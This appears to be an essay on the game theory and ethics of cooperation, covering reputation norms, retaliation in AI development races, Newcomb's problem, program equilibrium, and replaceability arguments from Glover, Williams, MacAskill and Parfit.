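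Error-correcting rules can also spread without anyone designing them. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated players who copy more successful players and sometimes try a random strategy. In prisoner's dilemmas where full cooperation yields the highest joint payoff, populations of 1,000 reached it if players tried new strategies often enough, but populations of 100 often failed to. When cooperation broke down, it was usually because reciprocators had gradually become too lenient. Large populations had a greater variety of strategies, which slowed this drift. A race among three or four companies offers far less opportunity for trial and error.

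### Justified defection among strangers

Standing matters even more when someone other than the victim retaliates. In models of indirect reciprocity, people who may never meet again use reputation to decide whether to help each other. In the usual version, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b.

The simplest way to judge donors is by their last act, so that helping earns a good name and refusing earns a bad one. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob, who was in good standing, and Carol then refuses to help Ann because of it. Under this rule Carol gets a bad name too, so Dan refuses to help her and gets one himself. A rule based on standing counts Carol's refusal as justified because Ann was in bad standing, so Dan helps Carol and only Ann has a bad name.

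If observers look only at acts, Carol would do better to help Ann and protect her own reputation, even though punishing Ann deters others from defecting. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, point out that following a rule of punishing defectors isn't in an individual's interest when observers judge this way. Panchanathan and Boyd show in *A tale of two defectors* that judging by acts alone cannot sustain cooperation once people make errors, whereas a rule based on standing can.

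Ohtsuki and Iwasa later searched 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging. Only eight, the "leading eight", were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what these have in common:

- People in good standing help each other and keep their good name by doing so.
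- Anyone who refuses to help a person in good standing gets a bad name.
- A person in good standing may refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their good name.
- A person in bad standing can recover by helping someone in good standing.

Only four of the eight assign a bad reputation to a person in good standing who helps someone in bad standing.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to chicken and assurance games as well as prisoner's dilemmas. The four merciful members of the leading eight are vulnerable in assurance games, where unconditional cooperators can spread among their followers. When errors are very rare, only one of the leading eight is among the highly cooperative systems that are stable in all three games. In all of these systems, players in bad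 standing make amends by cooperating with anyone, and observers approve of exactly those who do what the observers themselves would have done.

This second feature, which Peña and colleagues call consistency, requires a player who considers its own retaliation justified to accept the same retaliation when it is the offender.

### Two sincere accounts of who started it

All these results assume that everyone agrees on each player's standing. Contrite tit-for-tat copes well when a player makes the wrong move, but Boerlijst and colleagues show that it fails when a player misreads a move. In round 2 of the next table, both players cooperate but Row thinks Column has defected.

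| Round | Moves (Row, Column) | What Row believes | What Column believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C, C | Column defected without cause | Nothing is wrong |
| 3 | D, C | My defection was justified, and Column made amends | Row defected without cause |
| 4 | C, D | Column defected without cause again | My defection was justified, and Row made amends |
| 5 | D, C | My defection was justified, and Column made amends | Row defected without cause again |

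The feud continues until there is another error, and each player averages 2.5. Both are following the rule, and each believes that all its defections were replies. More contrition wouldn't help, because neither thinks it did anything wrong. Row and Column need either a shared record of what happened in round 2 or a rule that doesn't depend on who is to blame.

Generous tit-for-tat is one such rule. Another is Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After one mistaken or misread move, two Pavlov players both defect once and then both cooperate. But Pavlov cooperates with a permanent defector every second round, so it is a poor rule against a rival that might never stop defecting.

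Private opinions cause similar trouble in larger groups. In a doctoral thesis, Schmid (2021) found that adding generosity to the leading eight norms does not solve the problem when people have imperfect information, though grading reputations instead of labelling people simply good or bad can help. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) reports that, under one of these norms, people who judge carelessly do worse than others only while the general error rate is low, so judging carefully may not always benefit the individual.

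With more than two players, a player must also decide whom to punish. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that cooperation in groups rests on helping only if everyone in the group is in good standing. This limits the damage from a defector, but one bad reputation can halt cooperation for the whole group. In some three-player games, if good reputations become rare enough, players in bad standing have few chances to recover and cooperation can stay low.

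### Retaliation and grudges

A player using grim trigger defects forever once the other player defects, so a single accidental defection ends cooperation. If each player has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, cooperation between two such players lasts about 50 rounds on average.

Punishment rarely has to be endless to deter defection. With the payoffs used here, a defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round of mutual defection. When δ is 0.9, the loss discounted to the time of the offence is 1.8 for one round of mutual defection and 3.42 for two. Two rounds are therefore enough to deter, and any further punishment needlessly lowers both players' payoffs.

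Both players also have a reason to call off an endless punishment, since each gets 1 while it lasts and would get 3 if they both cooperated again. If they expect to call it off immediately, the threat no longer deters defection. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this problem because the offender makes amends by cooperating while the injured player defects. The injured player gets 5 during the punishment and so has no reason to waive it.

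In the theory of standing, retaliation becomes a grudge once the original offender has regained good standing. Suppose a company breaks an agreed limit on AI development, then returns to it and accepts a period in which its rival exceeds the limit. The company is then back in good standing, so if the rival keeps exceeding the limit, it commits a new offence, even if it cites the original breach. That breach is still evidence about what the company will do next, but so is the company's later conduct.

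### Acts that stay hidden

Retaliation requires someone to notice the offence. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of reciprocity among AI agents, proves that if only the recipient sees what a donor does, and the two never meet again, universal defection is the only equilibrium.

When some defections come to light, cooperation has to be worth more to make up for those that don't. For Stern Judging, one of the leading eight, Glynatsi and colleagues derive the condition

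b/c > 1 / ((1 − h)(1 − e)(1 − 2m))

where h is the share of defections that pass for cooperation, e the share of intended help that fails, and m the chance that an observer assigns the wrong reputation. If e and m are both 5%, the benefit must be at least about 1.17 times the cost when every defection is visible, and 2.34 times when half are hidden.

Harsher penalties can sustain cooperation when information is poor, but they can also cancel out its benefits. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) gives conditions for cooperation in a model where people can give up some of their own payoff to punish those in bad standing. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by c = 1 and raises the recipient's by b = 1.5, and half of all reputations are assigned at random. Refusing to help people in bad standing is then not enough to sustain cooperation. A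 punishment that takes 0.5 from the punisher and 1 from the target is enough, but it falls so often on people with undeserved bad reputations that the average payoff is zero, the same as if nobody cooperated.

Secrecy is also the best argument for long retaliation between two players. With δ at 0.9, the threat of two rounds of mutual defection deters only if at least 58% of defections are detected, while the threat of permanent defection deters if just 11% are. These figures assume no false alarms, and each false alarm does far more harm when the penalty is permanent. Two rivals that can inspect each other well can forgive quickly and still deter defection.

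### When one win ends the game

Repeated play protects cooperation only if the injured player can still retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a breach by racing for as long as the technology lasts. In a race for a decisive advantage, the injured player may not get the chance to retaliate.

The grim trigger condition can be adapted to show how much this matters. Suppose that a player who defects against a cooperator has a probability k of winning outright, and then gets T in every later round. Otherwise the other player retaliates forever, as before. The threat now deters only if:

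δ(1 − k) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and the usual payoffs, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation as long as k, the chance that one defection wins the race, is below about 44%. If one defection is certain to win, the threat fails however patient the players are, and they are in effect playing a single-round game. Rivals who disagree about how decisive a lead in AI would be may therefore disagree about whether retaliation can sustain an agreement, even if both care a lot about the future.

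Retaliation in such a race may also do irreversible harm. In a computer tournament, each player loses a few points in two rounds of mutual defection. If each round of racing carried a 10% chance of disaster, two rounds would carry a 19% chance, and a disaster could prevent the players from ever resuming cooperation. A safer reply would penalize the offender without speeding up the race, for instance by withholding computer chips or access to markets.

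## Whether similar reasoners should expect to choose alike

In a single round, neither player can retaliate, and Row gets more by defecting whatever Column does. This argument for defection treats Column's choice as fixed. Some philosophers object that if Column thinks much as Row does, Row should expect them both to choose alike, and so is choosing between a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

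### The other prisoner as a predictor

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a closely related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, famous in 1969. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. People who take one box nearly always find the million. But by the time the player chooses, the money is either there or not, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

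Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and declining it causes the other to receive $1 million. T is then $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is nothing, which is a prisoner's dilemma. As in Newcomb's problem, each prisoner can be sure of the thousand, may also get a million, and cannot affect whether he gets the million.

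Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma seem to differ only in that the million depends on a prediction in the first and on the other prisoner's choice in the second. Lewis argues that this difference is inessential. The prediction need not come before the player's choice, as long as the player cannot influence it. One way to predict what the player will do is to build a replica of the player, put it in the same situation and watch. The replica need not be exact, and the most readily available rough replica is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

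Even a very rough likeness between the prisoners can be enough to create the puzzle. With the sums of money Lewis uses, the two ways of reasoning about Newcomb's problem conflict once the chance that the prisoners choose alike exceeds 50.05%. Lewis wanted to show that Newcomb's problem arises in real life, since prisoner's dilemmas are common. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepts the equivalence of the two problems only in some cases. Lewis himself allows that if the players are too unlike, or tend to choose at random, everyone can agree that defection is rational.

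### Two ways of calculating

According to evidential decision theory, a player should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given everything that choosing it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory differs in that the player should consider only what the act would cause.

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let p be the chance that Column chooses as Row does, whichever choice Row makes. On the evidential view:

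- Cooperating is worth 3p + 0(1 − p), or 3p.
- Defecting is worth 1p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 3p is more than 5 − 4p, so p must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). In the two-developer race with C at 1, the threshold is about 83%, because mutual care is only slightly better than mutual speed and a developer that is careful when the other is not loses nearly everything.

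A causal theorist instead starts from q, the chance that Column cooperates, and keeps it the same for both of Row's options. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, which is positive whatever q is. Lewis holds this view even for players who are certain that they will decide alike.

People who take one box can point out that they end up richer. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the players never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it. Causal theorists often add a medical example in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would then be good news about one's genes but would not change them.

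Leslie (1991) finds this unconvincing when the resemblance is close enough. He imagines a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he wants a bird over there killed, he need only throw a stone at the matching bird here, because his double will do the same. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causing for practical purposes. The disagreement is over whether a player has a reason to do something that guarantees a good result without causing it. More information about the other player would show how close the resemblance is, but it would not resolve that disagreement.

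### Twenty friends and a division sum

*Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985) recounts how the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested the question on twenty friends in 1983. Each was to make a single choice, without consulting the others. That choice would be played against each of the other nineteen, earning $5, $3, $1 or nothing each time. If everyone cooperated, each would earn $57, and if everyone defected, each would earn $19.

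Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate. He argued that if reasoning determines the answer, everyone who reasons well will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Rational players therefore know that they will all choose alike, and that each will get $57 if they all cooperate but only $19 if they all defect. A player who thinks, "They will all cooperate, so I can defect and collect $95," has forgotten that the others can think so too. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so. He thinks they should cooperate even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes.

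Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Robert Axelrod, who had run the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Not all the cooperators followed Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

The standard objection is that people who reach the same conclusion do not cause each other to reach it. A girl who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 does not change anyone else's answer. Hofstadter agrees, but says the correction changes what she expects the other papers to contain. The example also counts against him, because the girl cannot decide between 49 and 39 by asking which answer she would like everyone to have written. If the dominance argument is sound, all rational players conclude that they should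 defect, even though they would all be richer if the argument were wrong. Binmore (2015) puts the objection briefly in *Why all the fuss?*, where he recalls silently replying "I am not everybody; I am just me" when his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved as he did.

The friends' answers also suggest that ordinary similarity is only weak evidence that two players will choose alike. If we pick two of the twenty at random, the chance that they chose alike is 56%. A player who began by thinking every split equally likely, and treated their own choice as a sample of one, should put the chance that another player matches them at two thirds. That is still below 5/7, so even an evidential theorist would defect. To cooperate, an evidential theorist playing Row would need some reason to think that the same considerations will move Column in the same direction, beyond knowing that both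 players are clever.

### People who can recognise each other

Similarity might matter in a less mysterious way if players could see one another, which Hofstadter's could not. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier contrasts straightforward maximisers with constrained maximisers. Straightforward maximisers always do what serves them best at the time, so they defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they recognise as constrained maximisers and defect against the rest. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser whom everyone recognises gets 1. Gauthier concludes that a self-interested person has good reason to become a constrained maximiser.

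The conclusion depends on how often people are fooled. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers who always recognise each other but mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own with probability x. A constrained maximiser then gets 2 − 0.5x on average, and a straightforward one gets 1 + 2x, so constrained maximisers do better if x is below 40%. If only one person in ten is constrained, the threshold falls to about 15%.

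Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, says game theorists call the idea that people can reliably signal such dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and adds that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit. Gauthier's defenders can reply that people need only be translucent, meaning that others can often guess their intentions, and the figures above leave room for some deceit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public. But a committed builder in Baliga and Sjöström's model has every reason to pass for a dove, and a government has more help than an individual in disguising its intentions.

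Some critics, including Binmore, have also accused Gauthier of contradicting the logic of game theory. If payoffs by definition reflect what a player would choose in the game itself, then anyone who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, avoids this problem by taking payoffs to represent what people prefer when they have nobody else's decision to consider. On that reading, the claim that rational players can cooperate may be false, but it is not a contradiction.

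I find no such easy escape from the objection in MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*.

 

Suppose the other player moves first and cooperates, relying on my disposition to do the same. I already have their cooperation, so dropping the disposition would raise my payoff from 3 to 5. Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, and that nobody would trust a disposition its owner could drop. MacIntosh responds that this explains why people would want to bind themselves, but not why keeping the bargain is rational when the time comes to act. He thinks constrained maximisers must come to prefer cooperating with their own kind. That would solve the problem, but only by lowering T below R, so two of them would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

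Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, presses the point with a desert island example. You regularly threaten to set off a bomb in order to enslave me, and my only protection is to become someone who visibly ignores threats. I do so, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I hand over a coconut. It was rational to acquire the disposition, yet acting on it now would kill us both. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, but later revised his view. By *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier, 2013), he held that rational players should carry out an agreed outcome that leaves no mutual gain unclaimed, instead of each seeking the best reply to the others. This directly denies the standard theory, and it gives someone who accepts the dominance argument little reason to change their mind.

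### Programs that can read each other

A computer program can do what Gauthier wanted people to do, because others can inspect it and it runs as written. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This works in a single round, without trust or retaliation. It also satisfies causal decision theory, because changing one's program causes the other program to defect. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard.

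Tennenholtz proves more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any combination of strategies, including randomised ones, that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to, which is 1 here. The bargain can be unequal. For example, if Row always cooperates and Column does so 80% of the time, Row gets 2.4 and Column 3.4, and neither gains by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to agree on a bargain and its exact wording.

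Relying on exact wording is a serious weakness, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls such equilibria "very brittle" and studies programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts. These programs can get stuck in an endless loop, each simulating the other.

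Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop with a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the opponent plays against it and copies that move. If the probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. The last step is cooperation and each earlier step copies it, so two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects gets only 1.04 against it. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat, with a simulation in place of the previous round.

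Cooper and colleagues suggest that these models could apply to AI agents, commitments, and institutions that are transparent to each other. In each case, every player must be able to check that the procedure it reads is the one the other will use. A company's published safety policy does not meet that condition if its managers can set the policy aside.

### Once the other has defected

Suppose Row opens Column's envelope and finds a defection. Row's choice can no longer be evidence about Column's, so an evidential theorist compares a payoff of 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defects. Hofstadter's argument no longer supports cooperation either, since he says that players who consider their decisions independent should defect. A constrained maximiser defects against someone who has shown no constraint, and Tennenholtz's program defects against any program unlike itself. Row should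 still cooperate only under a rule that ignores what the other player does, such as acting as one would want everyone to act.

If the envelope shows that the other player cooperated, an evidential theorist again defects, to get 5 instead of 3, while a constrained maximiser cooperates if they recognise the other player as one too. Evidential reasoning therefore supports cooperation only while the other's choice is unknown. People in experiments also cooperate more when they don't know the other's choice.

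Being confident that Column will defect is different from having seen Column's choice, because Row's own choice can still be evidence of what Column will do. Suppose Row thinks there is a 90% chance that both will defect, an 8% chance that both will cooperate, and a 1% chance of each mixed outcome. Row is then 91% sure that Column will defect. But if Row cooperates, the chance that Column does too is eight in nine. On the evidential view, cooperating is worth 2.67 and defecting 1.04, so Row should cooperate despite expecting Column to defect.

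"They will defect regardless" rules this out because it implies no connection between the two choices, whether through similar thinking, a recognisable disposition or a program that reads Row's. Defecting is then better by 1 + q on both the evidential and the causal calculations. The argument therefore depends on the word "regardless", and a high probability of defection is not enough to support it.

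People who say that a rival will race whatever they do often add that anyone in their position would race too. A causal decision theorist can believe both claims, since the same commercial pressure may drive two companies without either influencing the other. For an evidential decision theorist, the second claim undermines the first. If the same pressures and reasoning produce both companies' decisions, a company that decides to hold back has some evidence that its rival will hold back too, unless its decision only shows that it is less typical than it thought.

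## The argument that the outcome would be the same anyway

"They will do it regardless" can also be a moral defence. A scientist who joins a weapons programme may admit that the world would be better without it, but add that someone else would take the job if he refused. This is the replaceability argument, that an act does no harm, or is permissible, because someone else would otherwise do it. It can persuade people who care about everyone's interests and would never use their own payoff to defend defection.

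The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If I refuse to do this, someone else will do it.
2. The outcome will then be at least as bad as if I had done it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
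4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

The first two premises are predictions, and the third is a moral principle that no evidence about replacements can establish. Glover notes that if the argument works, it is hard to think of a terrible act it would not excuse, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. He does not think this refutes the argument. He is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts the third premise and looks for weaknesses in the other two.

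### George the chemist

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain on his wife is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George objects that he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone without such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

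Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so it seems that they must tell George to take the job. Williams doubts that he should take it, and objects to treating the answer as obvious. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do. He connects this idea with integrity. George's revulsion expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and to weigh it as just another unpleasant feeling, he would have to disregard his own convictions.

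Glover replies that a person who keeps his hands clean while others suffer for it gives his own purity too much weight. Setting a moral feeling aside also does not always destroy someone's integrity. A person revolted by experiments on animals may consider their medical value and decide that the first reaction was excessive. We can also admire a man who cannot bring himself to do something and still think he made the wrong choice. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) adds the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx. Engels arguably showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

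These replies show that acting with integrity can have bad consequences and that people can misjudge what integrity requires, but they don't prove the third premise. Williams did not claim that integrity should always take priority. In his companion case, a captain will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. Jim can see the nineteen people he would save, but George has to rely on an older colleague's forecast of how hard a stranger would work.

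### What a refusal changes

Even if someone else would take the job, refusing it can change the outcome in several ways:

- Nobody may step in after all.
- The replacement may do more harm, or less, than the person who refused.
- The work may stop while the employer looks for a replacement.
- The replacement gives up whatever they would otherwise have done.
- The refusal may influence other people.

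Suppose George's post ends on a fixed date in five years, and his research would do 100 units of harm by then. If he refuses, there is an 80% chance that the laboratory finds someone else. That person would do 120 units of harm over a full five years, but hiring them takes six months, which prevents 12 of those units. They would also give up useful work worth 10 units. George's refusal would also influence a few colleagues, which would prevent 2 units of harm elsewhere.

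| Effect of refusing | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may step in | 20% × 100 | +20 |
| A replacement would be more zealous | 80% × (100 − 120) | −16 |
| The post stays empty for six months | 80% × 12 | +9.6 |
| A replacement leaves useful work | 80% × (−10) | −8 |
| Colleagues are influenced | | +2 |
| **Total** | | **+7.6** |

Refusing is better by 7.6 units, although a more zealous chemist will probably take the job. Accepting is better only if the chance of replacement is above about 86%. If replacement is certain, as the older chemist claims, George prevents 16 units of harm by accepting. So his decision depends on whether replacement is certain or only probable, much as the decision to deploy before a rival depended on the probability ρ.

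The replacement's zeal matters just as much. If the replacement would work exactly as George would, refusing is slightly better even when replacement is certain. The benefit of the delay cancels the loss of the replacement's useful work, and George's refusal still has a good influence on colleagues. Delay can be the largest effect when governments could use the time, as York argued about the hydrogen bomb.

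The table leaves out what George would do instead. Glover puts this first, because a scientist who turns down weapons work on principle is likely to look for something useful to do. If George found other research worth 20 units, refusing would be better even if a more zealous scientist were certain to replace him. His family's needs and his poor job prospects are reasons to accept. He could also take the job and work as slowly as he could without being dismissed, but Glover warns that this would require constant lying, which is hard to confine to one part of a life.

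Glover and Williams disagree about how much a scientist's refusal to do weapons research would influence colleagues. Glover expects that a principled refusal would slightly lower their opinion of such research, and that a scientist who took the job and then campaigned against the work would look like a hypocrite. Williams thinks George is too obscure to set a precedent and that his colleagues have probably made up their minds. The influence of a refusal depends largely on who refuses, and Glover himself contrasts an unknown scientist with Bertrand Russell.

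Influence can also build on itself. In a run on a currency, each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. Glover calls such processes spirals. A refusal that started one could do far more good than the 2 units above, but he concedes that we can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow. George would need some sign that other chemists were close to refusing before he gave this possibility much weight.

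### Where replacements come from

MacAskill uses replaceability to compare careers. If Sophie takes a job with a charity and saves ten lives a week, but the next-best candidate would have saved nine, then her taking the job saves only one extra life a week.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the Simple Analysis and argues that it is incomplete, because the candidate whom Sophie displaces will take another job and displace someone else, and so on down a chain. Suppose that Ben, the displaced candidate, saves eight lives a week at a second charity, in a job where Carla would have saved six. Carla then takes a job that saves nobody. With Sophie in the first job, the two charities save eighteen lives a week. Without her they would save fifteen, so her difference is three lives a week rather than one.

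The same reasoning applies to harmful jobs. If George's replacement comes from another weapons laboratory, that laboratory has a vacancy to fill. The vacancy passes from one laboratory to another until a post stays empty or someone enters from outside the field. If trained chemists are scarce, George's refusal may leave the whole field one chemist short, even though his post is filled within months. If fifty qualified applicants are waiting, his refusal will hardly reduce the number of chemists in the field.

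In a market, replacement is usually partial, and we can estimate its size. If a seller withdraws one unit from a market of 100, the price rises, so some buyers buy less and other sellers supply more. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which other sellers' output rises.

If the price rises by p per cent, buyers give up e_d × p units and other sellers add about e_s × p units. Together these must make up for the missing unit, so p = 1/(e_d + e_s). Consumption therefore falls by:

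e_d / (e_d + e_s)

With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, each unit a seller withdraws reduces consumption by one third of a unit, and other sellers replace the remaining two thirds. "Someone else will sell it" is then mostly true, but a seller who withdraws 300 units still prevents the consumption of about 100. Consumption would fall by 9% of the amount withdrawn if other sellers could expand more easily, with a supply elasticity of 5, and by the full amount if they could not expand at all.

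The fractions are reversed for a buyer. When a person stops buying one unit, the price falls slightly and others buy more, so output falls by e_s/(e_d + e_s), or two thirds of a unit here. These formulas hold for small changes in a competitive market. Supply tends to be less elastic in the short run because factories take time to build, so a seller's withdrawal often reduces output most at first.

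### Taking a harmful job in order to do good

MacAskill's main proposal is that people who want to do good should often take a well-paid job and donate much of their income. He guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good this way as by working for a charity. Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two, because he assumes that half the good done in the charity job would happen anyway. The remaining factor of 20 comes from donating enough to pay two charity workers, at charities ten times as effective.

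Replaceability matters more when the well-paid job is itself harmful. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. MacAskill argues that if she causes no more emissions than the person who would otherwise have had the job, she makes nobody worse off, while her donations make some people better off. Anyone threatened by climate change should want her to take the job.

This assumes that the company employs the same number of engineers either way. If one more willing engineer makes hiring slightly cheaper, the industry may expand. With the elasticities above, her arrival would add about a third of a job. Her donations might easily outweigh the extra emissions, but she could no longer say that she had made nobody worse off.

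A replacement may also harm different people. MacAskill's example is a trader whose speculation on wheat makes prices less stable for the global poor. Even if she does less damage than her replacement would, she harms some people who would have been unharmed if she had not taken the job. He thinks taking it can still be preferable if she reduces the total harm, or if her donations do much more good than her work does harm, because the harm is an unintended side effect.

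MacAskill doesn't extend his proposal to contract killers, concentration camp guards or child traffickers, partly because a decent person could hardly do such work and doing it would discredit the idea of earning money to give away. But he also says there are strong reasons against these jobs that have nothing to do with consequences. This is a large concession, because even certain replacement by someone equally bad would then not make every job permissible. Todd gives consequences more weight, arguing that the consequences of the work itself usually determine which career is ethically preferable, even after allowing for moral constraints and the harmful signals a career may send.

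The practical objections are that people may fail to get these jobs, burn out because they hate them, or gradually adopt their colleagues' values. MacAskill suggests that they make a public or even legally binding promise to donate. A binding promise protects the donations, but it does less to protect the person's judgement about whether the job has become too harmful to keep.

### When several people each do enough

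The third premise leads to an absurd conclusion when the other person also acts. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either shot alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs. If either of them had not fired, the man would still have died, so the third premise implies that neither did anything wrong.

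Parfit concludes that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He defines the group responsible for the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, which includes X and Y but excludes bystanders.

Two countries in an arms race that each blame the other are like X and Y. If both build weapons, and either arsenal alone would have been enough to cause a catastrophe, neither country can use the other's arsenal as an excuse. George's case is different because only he acts. The chemist who would have replaced him never does the research, so George's act isn't part of a set of harmful acts. Parfit's principle is therefore a stronger reply to "they are doing it too" than to "they would have done it".

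Parfit himself relies on replaceability when the act is a good one. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. I could be one of the four, but if I go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own, a fifth person will take my place. I should save the ten because the miners will live either way, even though my share of their rescue would be twenty lives if all five of us went.

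Parfit says that people have no moral reason to join a group they believe is already large enough to provide the whole benefit, so a superfluous helper may stop helping. He doesn't excuse wrongdoers on the same grounds. If he did, X and Y could both shoot without acting wrongly, as long as each expected the other to shoot.

The weak point is deciding who belongs to the group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count among those who cause the harm. The definition of the smallest group does not always settle this. When five people stand on a platform that needs four, the miners would have died if any two had stayed away, so ten different pairs qualify as the smallest group. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted his principles exclude the acts he wanted them to cover. She argues that appeals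 to groups fail unless they explain how one person's act could play a significant part in bringing about the result.

### Small chances and small effects

"One more makes no difference" often means only that one more is very unlikely to make a difference. Parfit considers a voter with a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit per person, which may well outweigh the trouble of voting. He adds that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one in a million chance of killing a million people.

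Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order. On average, then, buying one chicken causes one more to be raised and killed, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

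In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2018), Budolfson rejects the expected-effect argument. A long supply chain may separate a shopper from a farm, and waste and inefficiency along it absorb small changes in sales. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson notes that this buffer is much smaller for petrol than for meat. Norcross, who has used the expected-effect argument against eating meat, answers that more complicated supply chains do not defeat the argument.

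A simple model shows what must be true for each side to be right. Suppose a producer adds or removes 1,000 chickens whenever weekly sales cross a threshold, the thresholds are 1,000 sales apart, and average sales lie halfway between two adjacent thresholds. The expected effect of one purchase then depends on how much sales vary from week to week. The table assumes that weekly sales follow a bell curve.

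| Standard deviation of weekly sales | Expected effect of buying one chicken |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00003 chickens |
| 250 | 0.43 chickens |
| 500 | 0.99 chickens |

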